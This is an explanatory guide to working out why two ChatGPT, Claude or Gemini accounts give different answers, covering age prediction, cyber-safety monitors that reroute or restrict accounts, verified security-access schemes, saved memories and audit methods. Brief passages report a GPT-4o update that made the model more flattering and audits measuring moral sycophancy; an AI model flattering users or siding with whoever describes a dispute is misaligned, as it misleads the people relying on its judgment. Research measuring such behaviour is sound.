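Suppose a 34-year-old maths tutor uses ChatGPT to check his pupils' homework. An updated age prediction moves his account into ChatGPT for Teens, and the next time he pastes in an algebra problem, ChatGPT asks what he has tried. A colleague who sends the same problem gets the solution. If the tutor suspected a saved memory about his pupils and deleted it, he probably still wouldn't get direct answers.

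Users can check their age category under "Account" in ChatGPT's settings. OpenAI also sends an email and shows a prompt in ChatGPT when a new prediction moves an adult's account into the teen version. The adult can then verify their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen protections and OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

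After a user verifies their age, the switch out of the teen version may take a short time to apply fully, so a prompt sent a minute later could still get the old kind of answer. An account can also leave the teen version without verification if ChatGPT later classifies the user as an adult, so two rounds of a test a month apart may fall before and after that change. Verification isn't available for every account, and for a while the mobile apps showed the option even to people who couldn't use it.

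Age prediction reached the EU after the January launch. OpenAI's blueprint for youth safety in Europe said only that it would come "soon". In Italy, Persona may ask for both an ID and a selfie. The gaming site CPG reported that an earlier version of OpenAI's help page gave users in Italy 60 days after a prompt to verify, or they would lose certain features, which the page did not name. The late-2026 version no longer mentions the 60 days, but it tells anyone notified that they must verify to meet the deadline in the notice.

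Anthropic's age checks have a different effect because Claude's consumer product is only for adults. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor, and reinstates them if the user passes an age check through Yoti, another verification company. Because an age flag stops someone from using Claude altogether, it can't explain why Claude gives two people different answers.

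The mobile app may also be blocked for a user who hasn't said anything suspicious to Claude. New laws in some US states require app stores to verify users' ages and share them with developers. Anthropic uses this information to block people the store lists as under 18, and is introducing the restriction state by state. Anthropic can't correct a wrong age in the store's records, so the user has to contact Apple or Google.

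Anthropic also checks some users' identities. Gizmodo reported that the company announced in December 2025 that it was flagging suspected minors, and began working with Persona in April 2026. Gizmodo described the Persona check as age verification, but Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may also ask users for ID when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of routine platform checks.

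### How OpenAI handled suspected hacking

Flags for suspected hacking can change which model answers. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, a level that requires extra safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out.

Defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing a system or someone planning to break into it. A single prompt may not show which it is, so OpenAI also looked at how an account behaved over time.

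OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes two-stage monitoring. A fast classifier first checked whether a prompt or answer concerned cybersecurity. If it did, a second model analyzed the content and assigned it to one of several categories. Low-risk work included educational uses. High-risk work, such as scanning systems for weaknesses on a large scale, had legitimate uses but could also help an attacker. Harmful actions included stealing passwords or data.

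The results could affect one request or the whole account. OpenAI could send a risky request to a less capable model, which OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* identifies as GPT-5.2. It also recorded strikes against each account, and people reviewed some high-risk cases. Depending on what they found, OpenAI could warn the user, restrict access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. People who often did high-risk security work had to verify their identity to keep those capabilities.

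At launch, some of the checks applied to whole accounts. OpenAI said that affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining its Trusted Access programme, and that it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases. Until then, someone with a flagged account who asked for help with the colour of a button might have got GPT-5.2, while a colleague on the same plan got GPT-5.3-Codex. ChatGPT's switching on emotional topics, by contrast, happens message by message.

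The monitor was bound to flag some legitimate work. OpenAI tested the monitor's second stage on deliberately difficult examples labelled by security experts. Only 37.1% of the user prompts and 24.1% of the model answers it flagged were high-risk or harmful. Accepting these false alarms allowed it to catch more of the dangerous material, and it flagged 77.8% of the risky prompts and 88.8% of the risky answers.

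These percentages don't apply to everyday use, where most security questions are easier to judge. But most flags could still be wrong there, because dangerous requests are presumably rare. If 100 out of 100,000 security prompts are dangerous, a monitor that catches 78 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones would raise about 500 false alarms. Only about one flag in seven would be correct. OpenAI called enforcement against whole accounts "a relatively coarse-grained tool".

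### The wrong flags of February 2026

Within a week of GPT-5.3-Codex's launch, programmers complained that they had been moved to an older model. In *Ask HN* (2026), a Pro subscriber describes using GPT-5.3-Codex on the morning of 12 February and says it suddenly became slower and felt different that afternoon. The user switched on Codex's logs and found that an answer had come from GPT-5.2. The problem later came back, even though the user had by then verified their identity.

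The log is better evidence than most users have, because it records which model responded. It doesn't show why OpenAI's system used that model. The user suspected the cyber safeguards, which fits OpenAI's description of them, but the user didn't say in the post what they had been working on.

A bug at OpenAI reportedly caused some of the mistaken flags, and the company appears to have fixed it. *Cyber Safety* does not give the number of wrongly flagged accounts. OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", and acknowledged that they might occasionally flag legitimate work or work unrelated to security. If the system flags accounts and not just single requests, that small portion can still include all the work of some users.

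Many users couldn't easily have known that their requests had been rerouted. When OpenAI published its explanation, only the latest test version of Codex's command-line tool showed a notice when this happened, with notices for other versions due within days. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user accused OpenAI of taking the model away because of false alarms. The thread also includes instructions, apparently from OpenAI, for users to verify their identity to get the model back.

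Identity verification could therefore restore the model even for someone OpenAI had flagged by mistake, so a successful verification doesn't show that the flag was justified. The Pro subscriber's experience suggests that verification didn't always work. And if OpenAI happened to fix a fault on the day a user verified, the user could easily have credited the verification instead.

This difference between accounts no longer exists. By June 2026, both models were no longer available in Codex on ChatGPT plans, according to the title of an OpenAI forum thread in which KenkoGeek (2026) asked for GPT-5.3-Codex back. OpenAI kept the account-based approach for newer models.

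### Verified access to security models

OpenAI's access programme, now called Daybreak, had two levels as of August 2026, according to the company. Daybreak Blue used GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer blocks on approved security work. Daybreak Red used GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, and required separate approval. Two programmers who both selected GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore get different answers to a question about a software vulnerability if only one of them had Daybreak Blue.

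According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which also covers the newer GPT-6 Cyber, Daybreak Blue applies only to the approved person or service, workspace or project, model and product. An engineer might therefore get full help in one project and a refusal in another. Even in the approved project, the system may block, slow or reroute a request that looks too risky, and the model may decline to help.

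A user can also lose access without doing anything wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue from the individual accounts the fault had affected. It apologised and asked users to apply again, but did not guarantee approval. If any of these users noticed more refusals that week, the removal was the cause.

In the API, a flag can affect people who never sent a suspicious prompt. If a company's traffic exceeds certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw the company's access to security models. If the company attaches an identifier to each user, OpenAI can restrict only the person concerned, after a human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. Someone who then tried a colleague's account for comparison would see the same error and might conclude that the service was down for everyone. OpenAI refers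 to a seven-day period for these limits, and users can contact support if they need access sooner.

Anthropic has a similar scheme. Under an earlier version of its rules, it blocked activities such as writing ransomware, even for verified users. The rules treated risky work with legitimate uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test a defence, as a separate category. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three levels of access that replaced a single level on 6 October 2026. Defence Access covers work such as analysing malware, and individuals on paid plans can apply. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test systems. Specialised Access is for tests of critical systems such as power grids.

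The Claude plan determines whether a colleague's account is a good control. On Team, approval applies to every user, so two colleagues should have the same cyber safeguards. On Enterprise, an administrator assigns access by role, so a security analyst may have access that an accountant lacks. On Pro, Max and Ultra, approval applies to the individual. The Free plan isn't eligible, so a free account can't match an approved paid one on security questions.

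Access can also change partway through a test. Anthropic aims to decide on Defence Access applications within two days, and on individual plans, access turns on automatically once an application is approved. If someone applies on Monday, Claude might refuse a question about malware that day and answer it on Wednesday. In organisations that use Claude through the API, Red Team Access covers up to 75 people. If an organisation exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose access until it has 75 people or fewer again, so adding one member can change the answers everyone else gets.

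These approvals affect only certain prompts. Anthropic says the programme adjusts its cyber safeguards but not those for other fields, such as biology. If two accounts give different answers about a recipe or a tenancy agreement, verified access for security work probably isn't the cause.

### Stricter filters and security alerts

Anthropic may also temporarily apply stricter safety filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies. According to its *Our Approach to User Safety*, detection models flag potentially harmful content, and safety filters may then block Claude's response. The "enhanced safety filters" make detection more sensitive, and Anthropic removes them after a period with few or no violations. The company says its detection sometimes flags harmless content and misses harmful content.

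Suppose the detection model gives each prompt a score from 0 to 1. The ordinary filter blocks prompts above 0.9, and the enhanced filter blocks those above 0.7. A novelist's question about poisons scores 0.8, so Claude answers it on an ordinary account and the filter blocks it on a flagged one. A request for a packing list scores 0.01 and passes on both. Anthropic doesn't publish its scores or thresholds, but a more sensitive filter should generally block borderline prompts and leave most prompts unaffected.

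A tester who tried only harmless prompts could therefore miss the flag. The flag might also expire before anyone investigated it. If the novelist deletes her memories and gets an answer three weeks later, the enhanced filter may have been lifted in the meantime.

Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts violate its policies. For API customers, Anthropic ties these warnings to violations across the whole account, so one programmer's prompts may lead to a warning that also covers a colleague's work. Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold for unusual activity while a member's own account remains in good standing. The login screen then lists the organisation on hold.

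OpenAI's suspicious-activity alerts concern account security and don't depend on whether anyone has asked for something dangerous. The reasons OpenAI lists for an alert include logins from unexpected places, sudden spikes in activity, sudden changes to settings and an unusual number of simultaneous sessions. It describes the alerts as often cautionary and doesn't say which features they can limit or whether they can change the text of an answer.

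### Inferred age as a borderline case

ChatGPT's age prediction is hard to classify because it is partly a conclusion about the user. Like user-adaptive state, it draws on the topics the user discusses and the times when they are active, and it can change as their behaviour changes. A new user on the same plan in the same country wouldn't necessarily have the same prediction. Its effects can also look like personalisation. When ChatGPT offers the maths tutor a guiding question instead of a solution, it is responding based on an estimate of what someone like him needs.

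The result of the age prediction can be called provider-side account state because OpenAI uses it to sort users into two groups and apply a standard set of protections to one of them, not to adapt answers to the tutor's interests or way of speaking. A 15-year-old who gives her real age at sign-up gets the same protections before she writes a message, so the state can exist without anything learned from her behaviour. OpenAI also offers verification as the way to correct a wrong category and doesn't mention deleting memories.

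The second argument is stronger for anyone comparing accounts, because they draw the distinction to find out whether a fault comes from the chatbot's notes about its user. A workable rule is to classify an inferred attribute by how it is used. It is provider-side account state if the provider uses it to decide what an account may do, even if the evidence came from the user's conversations, and user-adaptive state if the chatbot uses it to tailor an answer to the person. The age category and the cyber strikes are both provider-side account state.

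Under this rule, one conversation can produce both kinds of state. If the tutor writes "I have a chemistry test tomorrow" while trying out a worksheet, ChatGPT might save a memory that he is studying chemistry, and the message might also contribute to a lower age estimate. Only the memory is user-adaptive. Deleting it removes one possible cause of simpler explanations but leaves the other, so he would need to check his age category separately.

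The rule doesn't settle every case. A provider could tell the model that a user is probably 16, and the model might then avoid certain subjects and use simpler words. Avoiding the subjects would be a provider-side restriction, while the simpler wording would be closer to personalisation, though both came from the same age estimate. A tester who sees only the answer may not be able to tell them apart.

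### When the test sets off the flag

Testing an account can create the difference the tester is trying to explain. Suppose Ruth, who maintains a company's website, gets an odd refusal when she asks a chatbot to check her login page for weaknesses. She sends 60 versions of the request to find out which words cause it. Her colleague Omar sends ten from his account, so hers may be flagged when his is not.

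If the provider's monitor wrongly flags 5% of such requests, independently of one another, and restricts an account after three flags, Ruth's account has about a 58% chance of restriction, compared with about 1% for Omar's. If the system restricts only hers, she will get refusals where he gets answers. Her first refusal may have been sampling variation, but her test will have created a real difference between the accounts.

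Even if Omar also sent 60 requests, the system could still treat the two accounts differently. Each would have a 58% chance of restriction, and the chance that exactly one would be restricted is about 49%. The threshold and error rate in this example are invented, and real systems weigh other signals too. But any system that counts flags over time can turn small, random differences between two accounts into a lasting one.

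Ordinary troubleshooting can also resemble the behaviour that triggers OpenAI's security alerts, which includes sudden changes, simultaneous sessions and spikes in activity. Someone troubleshooting an account might switch memory off and on, sign in on three devices and send a month's worth of prompts in an evening. If an alert then limits a feature on that account, the control account will still have it. Automated prompting software may add to the problem, since OpenAI tells people with persistent restrictions to turn automation tools off.

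The order of events helps separate the original fault from the effects of the long test. If Ruth saved her first refusal, and Omar tried the same request that morning before either had sent anything else, the test can't have caused the difference between those two answers. If the refusals became more frequent only after her fortieth request, it's reasonable to suspect a new flag. She should note the time of any warning, email or change of model, and keep earlier answers separate from later ones.

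Trying to clear a flag also changes the account. If the maths tutor verifies his age and deletes his memories on the same evening, and ChatGPT goes back to giving him solutions, he won't know which step worked. He could verify his age first, wait for the change to take effect, and send the algebra problem again before deleting the memories.

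## What a difference between two accounts proves, and the controls it needs

Someone who blames a chatbot's memory for a fault usually argues like this:

1. The fault appears on account A and not on account B.
2. The difference is not due to chance.
3. The provider served both accounts alike.
4. Only the users' histories then differ.

If all four statements are true, it is reasonable to conclude that the chatbot's adaptation to A's user caused the fault. But a tester who has only compared two answers doesn't know that they are true.

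### Checking each step

To establish even that account A shows a fault and account B doesn't, both people must ask the same thing. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) found that Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, gave worse answers to prompts in English dialects whose speakers often face discrimination, and that typos widened the gap. If two colleagues each type a question in their own words, their phrasing or spelling could explain why only one gets a bad answer, so they should both paste the same text.

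Earlier requests can also affect the result. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters. The second search returned pages about the chain in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after about ten minutes, so they waited 11 minutes between searches. Waiting doesn't help with a chatbot, because earlier messages remain part of the conversation, so each trial needs a new chat.

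The people judging the answers also have to agree on what counts as the fault. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had research assistants grade ChatGPT's replies for traits such as flattery and encouragement of delusions. The correlation between two graders' scores was only 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match. A fault of tone is much harder to judge than a wrong date, so the tester should define it in writing beforehand and have someone grade the answers blind.

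A single pair of answers can differ through sampling variation alone, so both accounts need enough repeated trials to make a chance difference unlikely.

Establishing that the provider served both accounts alike is harder. Matching the plan, model and region removes the differences users can see, but an apparent match may not be enough. Hannák and colleagues rented 22 machines in one Amazon data centre in Virginia, and Google gave nine of them British results, probably because it had the wrong location for their IP addresses.

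Sending the prompts at the same time reduces the risk that an update arrives between the two tests. In their 2026 audit of chat interfaces, Wang and colleagues used software that waited until every session had opened a new chat and prepared the prompt. It then submitted the prompts within seconds of each other. Two people can do much the same by counting down over the phone.

Two accounts can still easily differ in their experiment arms and some trust-and-safety flags, so testing more than one control account helps. Wang and colleagues found that the choice of account made no significant difference to their results. But they had created the accounts for the study and given them the same settings, so the finding may not hold for accounts that people have used for years.

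Even if only the users' histories differ, a history can affect answers through the provider's own rules, as it did when ChatGPT misjudged the maths tutor's age. To find out whether the chatbot's notes are responsible, a tester has to change the notes and see whether the fault changes too.

### What to match and record

The tester should fill in this checklist for both accounts before the first prompt and check it again after the last one.

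| Setting | How to match it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Same plan, price and seat type | Remaining allowance before and after each batch |
| Workspace | Both personal, or the same workspace and role | The organisation's instructions and enabled models |
| Model | Same named model and thinking level | The name and tab shown, and any notice of a switch |
| Region | Same city, ordinary connections, no VPN | Country, network and location settings |
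| Interface | Same app or website, same language, newly reloaded | App version and any differences in the menus |
| Tools | Same tools switched on | Web search, plugins and connected apps |
| Restrictions | Same age category and verified access | Warnings, alerts and emails, with their times |
| Memory | As the test requires | Memory settings, saved memories, custom instructions and stored files |
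| Chat | A new chat of the same type for each trial | Ordinary or temporary, personalised or not |
| Prompt | Same pasted text, sent at the same time | The text, the time and the complete answer |

Testers can't always turn a feature off. Wang and colleagues couldn't disable web search in Gemini, so they began each prompt with an instruction not to use it. A tester who does this should use the same wording on both accounts and remember that the model may search anyway.

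### When both accounts show the fault

If account B shows the fault too, that doesn't prove it affects everyone, because the two accounts may be too similar. Two colleagues may share a plan, a city and a workspace, and the provider may have put their whole workspace in one experiment arm. A fault caused by any of these would appear on both accounts but might affect nobody outside the firm. The colleagues may also have told the chatbot the same wrong thing about a joint project, in which case each account's memory could cause the fault.

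To explain a difference between two accounts, a tester needs a control account that is as similar as possible. When both accounts share a fault, the tester should instead try accounts that are as different as possible, such as a friend's personal account in another country, on another plan and with memory off. If the fault appears there too, it is more likely to be global. If it doesn't, the tester can look for accounts that differ from the original in only one way, such as a personal account on the same plan in the same city.

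Another useful check is to ask the same question without signing in. A logged-out session has no subscription or saved memories, so a fault that appears there can occur without either. A correct answer there doesn't show that the subscription or memories caused the fault, because the logged-out session may use a different model. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE (2026)*, an audit of product recommendations, put 117 shopping questions to logged-out sessions of ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT's page didn't show which model was answering. When the researchers asked, ChatGPT named GPT-5.6 Luna, but they couldn't verify this.

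### Changing one account

A comparison of two accounts mixes the effect of the chatbot's notes with the effect of everything the provider has attached to each account. Let f(P, U) be the share of answers with the fault on an account with provider-side state P and user-adaptive state U, and let 0 stand for no user-adaptive state. If B has no memories or custom instructions, then:

f(P_A, U_A) − f(P_B, 0) = [f(P_A, U_A) − f(P_A, 0)] + [f(P_A, 0) − f(P_B, 0)]

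The difference between accounts A and B combines the effect of A's notes on account A with the effect of the provider treating the two accounts differently. Comparing A with B gives only the total of these two effects.

Suppose the fault appears in 80% of A's answers and 10% of B's. That gap of 70 percentage points doesn't by itself show that A's memory is the main cause. If the tester clears the memory and the fault still appears in 70% of A's answers, the memory accounts for only 10 points of the gap, and the other 60 come from how the provider treats the two accounts.

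Testing the same account before and after clearing its memory isolates the effect of the saved notes, because the plan, billing country, experiment arm and flags normally stay the same, including those only the company can see. If the fault returns when the tester restores the notes, a coincidental change by the provider becomes a less likely explanation.

The other half of the test is to run the prompt on B before and after copying A's memories and custom instructions there. This shows whether they are enough to produce the fault on B, since clearing them from A shows only whether they are necessary for the fault there.

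On ChatGPT, a tester can remove personalisation without deleting anything by using unpersonalised temporary chats. Users choose the setting before each temporary chat, so the tester can alternate between personalised and unpersonalised ones on the same account. If OpenAI changes something during the test, the change should affect both kinds of chat about equally.

Temporary chats also keep the test out of the chatbot's memory. A user who complains about the same mistake 20 times in ordinary chats may give ChatGPT a lot of new material about it. Saving a temporary chat in ChatGPT turns it into an ordinary chat that can affect later answers, so it's safer to paste the answers into a separate document.

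Copying takes more work. On ChatGPT, the owner of account B can paste in A's custom instructions and ask the chatbot to remember each of A's saved memories. For Claude, Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains how to view the stored memory in the settings, save it as text and import text from another service. The import tool should work in much the same way between two Claude accounts, though Anthropic designed it for people changing providers.

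Gemini has an import tool too, but Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* says it isn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, or on work, school or supervised accounts.

A person's saved memories can mention health problems or family matters, so she may not want to copy them all to a colleague's account. It is better to copy only the memories that might explain the difference, or to use a spare account that she controls.

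### A deadline that is always a week early

In a hypothetical case, Maya applies for grants for a theatre. She pastes a funder's notice into ChatGPT and asks when applications close. The correct date in the notice is 14 March, but ChatGPT answers 7 March in nine of her ten chats. Her colleague Tom has the same plan and model, works in the same office and sends the same prompt at the same times. He gets 14 March in all ten of his chats.

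Maya suspects her memory settings, but there are several other possible causes. For example, her account might be in an experiment that uses a different system prompt, or a fallback model might be misreading the notice.

She runs 20 temporary chats, alternating between personalised and unpersonalised. ChatGPT gives the wrong date in nine of the ten personalised chats and none of the others. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, and her plan and experiment arm were presumably the same throughout. The cause is probably something the unpersonalised chats leave out, though it could be a custom instruction or a plugin rather than a saved memory.

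Maya looks through her saved memories and finds one from the previous year: "Maya wants deadlines a week early to leave time for signatures." Tom asks ChatGPT to remember the same sentence with his own name in it, and gets 7 March in eight chats out of ten. After he deletes the note and waits for the deletion to take effect, he gets 14 March again. Maya now has good evidence that the note causes the error on more than one account.

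The result could have been less tidy. The table shows what each combination would support, assuming that enough trials have ruled out chance.

| Maya's account without her notes | Tom's account with her notes | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Fault disappears | Fault appears | Her notes cause the fault on both accounts |
| Fault disappears | No fault | Her notes matter on her account, perhaps only in combination with its provider-side state, or the copy was incomplete |
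| Fault remains | Fault appears | Her notes can cause the fault, but her account has another cause too, or she didn't clear everything |
| Fault remains | No fault | Provider-side state is the likelier cause, unless hidden information about her survived |

If the fault disappeared from Maya's account but didn't appear on Tom's, memory could still have played a part. Her account might use a model version that follows saved notes too literally, while Tom's uses one that doesn't. The GPT-4o update that made the model more flattering was a little like this, since saved memories sometimes amplified the flattery.

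If the fault remained on her account and didn't appear on his, she could stop editing her memories and go back to the checklist. She might learn more by trying a third account on another plan, or by running the same prompt a few weeks later.

When a long list of memories seems to be responsible, the tester can find the one causing the fault by repeatedly halving the list. On a spare account with 16 memories, she removes eight and repeats the prompt. If the fault remains, the cause is among the eight she kept; otherwise, it is among the eight she removed. Four rounds are enough to identify one memory out of 16 if only one is responsible and each round has enough trials.

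### What clearing and copying can miss

When a tester switches memory off, the service may remove the instructions for using the notes as well as the notes themselves, and that change to the system prompt could fix a fault by itself. To check this, the tester can leave memory on and replace the suspect notes with harmless ones of about the same length, such as facts about houseplants. If the fault then disappears, the content of the original notes probably mattered.

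But harmless notes may also cause errors. In their 2025 study of personalisation, Wang and colleagues added randomly chosen conversations by other users to factual questions that they sent to two models through the API. For 23% of the questions to GPT-4o mini and 25% of those to Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models gave at least one answer that hadn't appeared in ten runs without the added conversations. Another ten runs without them would also have produced some new answers, so these percentages overstate the effect. However, Gemini's overall scores with the conversations were consistently below all its scores without them, which is harder to attribute to chance and suggests that irrelevant history can make a model less accurate.

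Some information may remain after a user tries to delete it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove something completely to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, stored files and connected apps. Changes can take time to apply. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to refer to the information but doesn't delete its source. Switching memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user switches memory back on. If Maya's fault had continued after a quick deletion, she would have had to check all these places and repeat the test later before ruling out memory.

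The copy can also be incomplete. Claude extracts what it identifies as key information from imported text and may drop personal details unrelated to work. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that imports don't always succeed. The tester should compare B's memory with A's before testing B. Past chats are harder to copy than a list of notes, so even if B works normally, something in A's chat history could still be the cause.

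The provider can also change something between two tests of the same account. Kirgis and colleagues found that one API endpoint, an address through which programmers reach a model, behaved in completely opposite ways in two tests two months apart. OpenAI intends the endpoints they used to match the models in ChatGPT, so users of the app may have seen similar changes. If a tester deletes an account's memories between two tests, an update made in the meantime could therefore look like the effect of the deletion. Alternating the two conditions within an hour largely avoids this problem, although a long series of prompts can itself trigger a safety flag.

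### From search engines to chatbots

Comparing two users' results became popular before chatbots did. During the Egyptian revolution of 2011, the writer Eli Pariser showed that a search for "Tahrir Square" gave some people news of the protests and others links to travel agencies. He used the example to warn of a "filter bubble", in which people see only what an algorithm expects them to want. But the people he compared could also have differed in their location, the data centre that handled their searches or their experiment group.

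Hannák and colleagues designed their study, first published in 2013, to separate these causes. In each experiment, they used accounts that differed in one feature, plus a duplicate of one of them. To test the effect of gender, for example, they used one male account, one with gender set to "other" and two identical female ones. Any difference between the two female accounts had to be noise, so only a larger difference between accounts with different gender settings counted as personalisation. All the accounts ran the same 120 searches at the same moment, every day for 30 days, through the same data centre and from neighbouring network addresses.

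Location changed about one result in ten on Google, and signing in changed the order of the results. Age, gender, browser and search history had no measurable effect. In one experiment, ten accounts each searched for news 24 times a day and always clicked on their own assigned news site, but the site didn't rise in that account's results.

The researchers also recruited 300 real users and compared their results with those of new accounts. They attributed 11.7% of the Google results and 15.8% of the Bing results to personalisation. Most of the differences in the most personalised Google results came from location, even though every search had passed through the same server. Someone who saw only the difference between a real user's results and a new account's could easily have attributed it to years of searching. The finding about search history came from artificial histories that were only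 a month old, and it doesn't apply to chatbots that openly store notes on their users, but the duplicate account is still just as useful as a control.

Later audits of social media used accounts with histories that researchers had built deliberately. In the TikTok study, Pecher and colleagues used each account for a day to search for and watch videos on an assigned topic, then recorded what TikTok recommended over the following days. They included cooking as a neutral topic to see how strongly TikTok responds to any interest. A chatbot tester can similarly add a few prompts unrelated to the fault. If Maya's account also got simple sums wrong, a note about deadlines would be a poor explanation.

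Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. A language model operated each account according to one of 14 invented personalities. Accounts with the same personality followed the same instructions, but some showed X a different age, gender or location. On average, these changes made little difference to what X recommended, but they did matter for particular personalities, sometimes in opposite directions. A setting that has no effect on average could therefore still explain a fault in one person's account.

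The chatbot audits of 2026 mostly tried to remove personalisation. Wang and colleagues switched off memory and opened a new browser profile for each trial. Kirgis and colleagues bought ChatGPT Plus subscriptions for new email addresses and used temporary chats, so that one conversation wouldn't affect the next. These precautions suit studying how the product behaves for a typical new user. But a tester who wants to explain a fault on one established account has to keep that user's notes and vary them deliberately.

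### Terms of service and help from the provider

A provider's terms may limit how many accounts a person can open and restrict the use of software to operate them, so a tester should read the current version before starting. Wang and colleagues warn that terms of service may restrict browser automation even for research. They sent at most 150 prompts every three hours and paused for two hours whenever they reached a limit. They published their software with advice to follow the applicable terms and laws. A provider may prohibit multiple accounts or automated browsers even though researchers have used both.

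Morosini and colleagues cite a US court decision that they say allowed researchers to break platforms' terms, and they had a law clinic check their approach. The ruling may not apply in other countries, and it might not stop a company from closing the accounts. Small tests can avoid automation. Kirgis and colleagues had assistants paste the messages into ChatGPT by hand for 28 conversations of 20 turns each. Maya's temporary chats don't need software or a second account.

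A user can also ask the provider which model version produced a faulty reply, whether the account was in an experiment that affects answers, and whether any restriction applied. A request that asks these questions and gives the time of the reply is more likely to get a useful answer, though the company may decline to say. In the EU and the UK, data-protection law lets people request the personal data that a company holds on them, which might include an inferred age or a safety flag.

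OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains how users can export their data, although the available controls depend on the plan and workspace. It is worth exporting the data before deleting anything, because the export preserves the chats that may have caused the fault. The export may not list experiment groups.

In 2025 Wang and colleagues called on chatbot companies to explain how personalisation works and to share anonymised user profiles or realistic artificial ones. According to the 2026 audit, outsiders can't tell a new model from a new system prompt unless they can change one layer of the service at a time. Morosini and colleagues note that experiments run by the platforms give the strongest evidence, but such experiments are rare and happen only if the company is willing. With access to individual layers, a researcher could rerun Maya's prompt with only her notes removed, then restore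 the notes and change only the experiment arm.

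## Testing whether two accounts are served alike

Two accounts with matching settings can still differ in hidden ways. To check for this, a tester has to compare their answers under conditions where no difference is expected. Wang and colleagues did this in 2026 as a check on their larger audit of chat interfaces. Their check is useful because there are few public measurements of how much accounts on the same plan differ.

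### The Stanford audit

The audit covered seven systems: two in ChatGPT (GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking), three in Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two in Gemini (3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes). Wang and colleagues gave each system questions from nine benchmarks. Six test general abilities such as arithmetic and science, and for these the researchers cut the questions from 28,659 to 858. The other three test social bias, factual knowledge and moral sycophancy, the tendency to tell people they are in the right whichever side of a dispute they describe.

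The researchers sent each question five times through the chat interface and five times through the API, and collected about 102,000 answers. They matched the accounts, synchronised the prompts and sent all the requests from one network. Software scored the answers. One of the researchers reviewed 1,280 that it had marked wrong or unreadable, and agreed with its reading of 98.7% of them.

The seven systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in their chat apps, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven did better through the API, with differences ranging from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. The gap depended heavily on the benchmark. Claude Haiku avoided moral sycophancy 73% of the time through the API and only 44% in the Claude app. On three of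 the nine benchmarks, GPT 5.3 Instant did slightly better in ChatGPT than through the API. Changing the API's temperature and reasoning settings did not reproduce the chat results.

An API call is therefore a poor substitute for a control account. Two accounts in the same app should behave much more alike, because they share an interface and most of their instructions. Wang and colleagues needed this similarity because they had spread their five runs across several accounts.

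### Three accounts per provider

For the account check, the researchers took three accounts on the same plan from each provider. They sent each account 200 questions from the social bias benchmark three times, with the timing roughly matched across accounts. The table gives the share of correct answers. The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the three accounts were the same. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

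| System | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Instant | 93.9% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.8% | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet | 83.8% | 84.1% | 83.5% | 0.98 |
| Gemini Fast | 91.5% | 91.2% | 91.8% | 0.96 |

None of the differences was significant. The Claude and Gemini accounts were within 1.2 points of each other, but the second ChatGPT account scored about three points below the other two. The reported p-value for ChatGPT is 0.08, but recalculating it from the rounded percentages, with 600 answers per account, gives about 0.05, which is closer to the threshold. The researchers left out a few answers their software couldn't read, but that explains only a small part of the discrepancy.

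The Sonnet row has a larger problem. Sonnet scored about 84% on all three accounts here, but 93.1% on the same benchmark in the main part of the audit. Chance can't plausibly explain a nine-point drop on all three accounts. Haiku scored 84.0% in the main part, so the row may contain Haiku's answers, though this is only a guess. Someone may have mislabelled the row, or the software may have failed to select Sonnet in the model menu. In either case the audit has no account check for Sonnet, but if the answers are Sonnet's, it behaved quite differently during the check, which is then weak evidence of whether the accounts matched during the main runs.

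The audit also describes its chats inconsistently. According to the main text, every question went into a new chat, but according to an appendix, the main runs put all 200 bias questions in one session, with the earlier ones still in the conversation. In a separate check with a fresh request for each question, ChatGPT scored 93.7% versus 93.9% in the main runs, and Haiku scored 83.1% versus 84.0%. Earlier questions therefore probably had little effect on the average scores. However, when answers share a conversation, one odd reply can affect later ones, so 200 answers provide less information than 200 separate chats would.

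The ChatGPT accounts were on the Enterprise plan, while the Claude and Gemini accounts were on personal Pro plans. If the Enterprise accounts shared a workspace, and therefore an experiment arm, they may have been more alike than two random Plus accounts.

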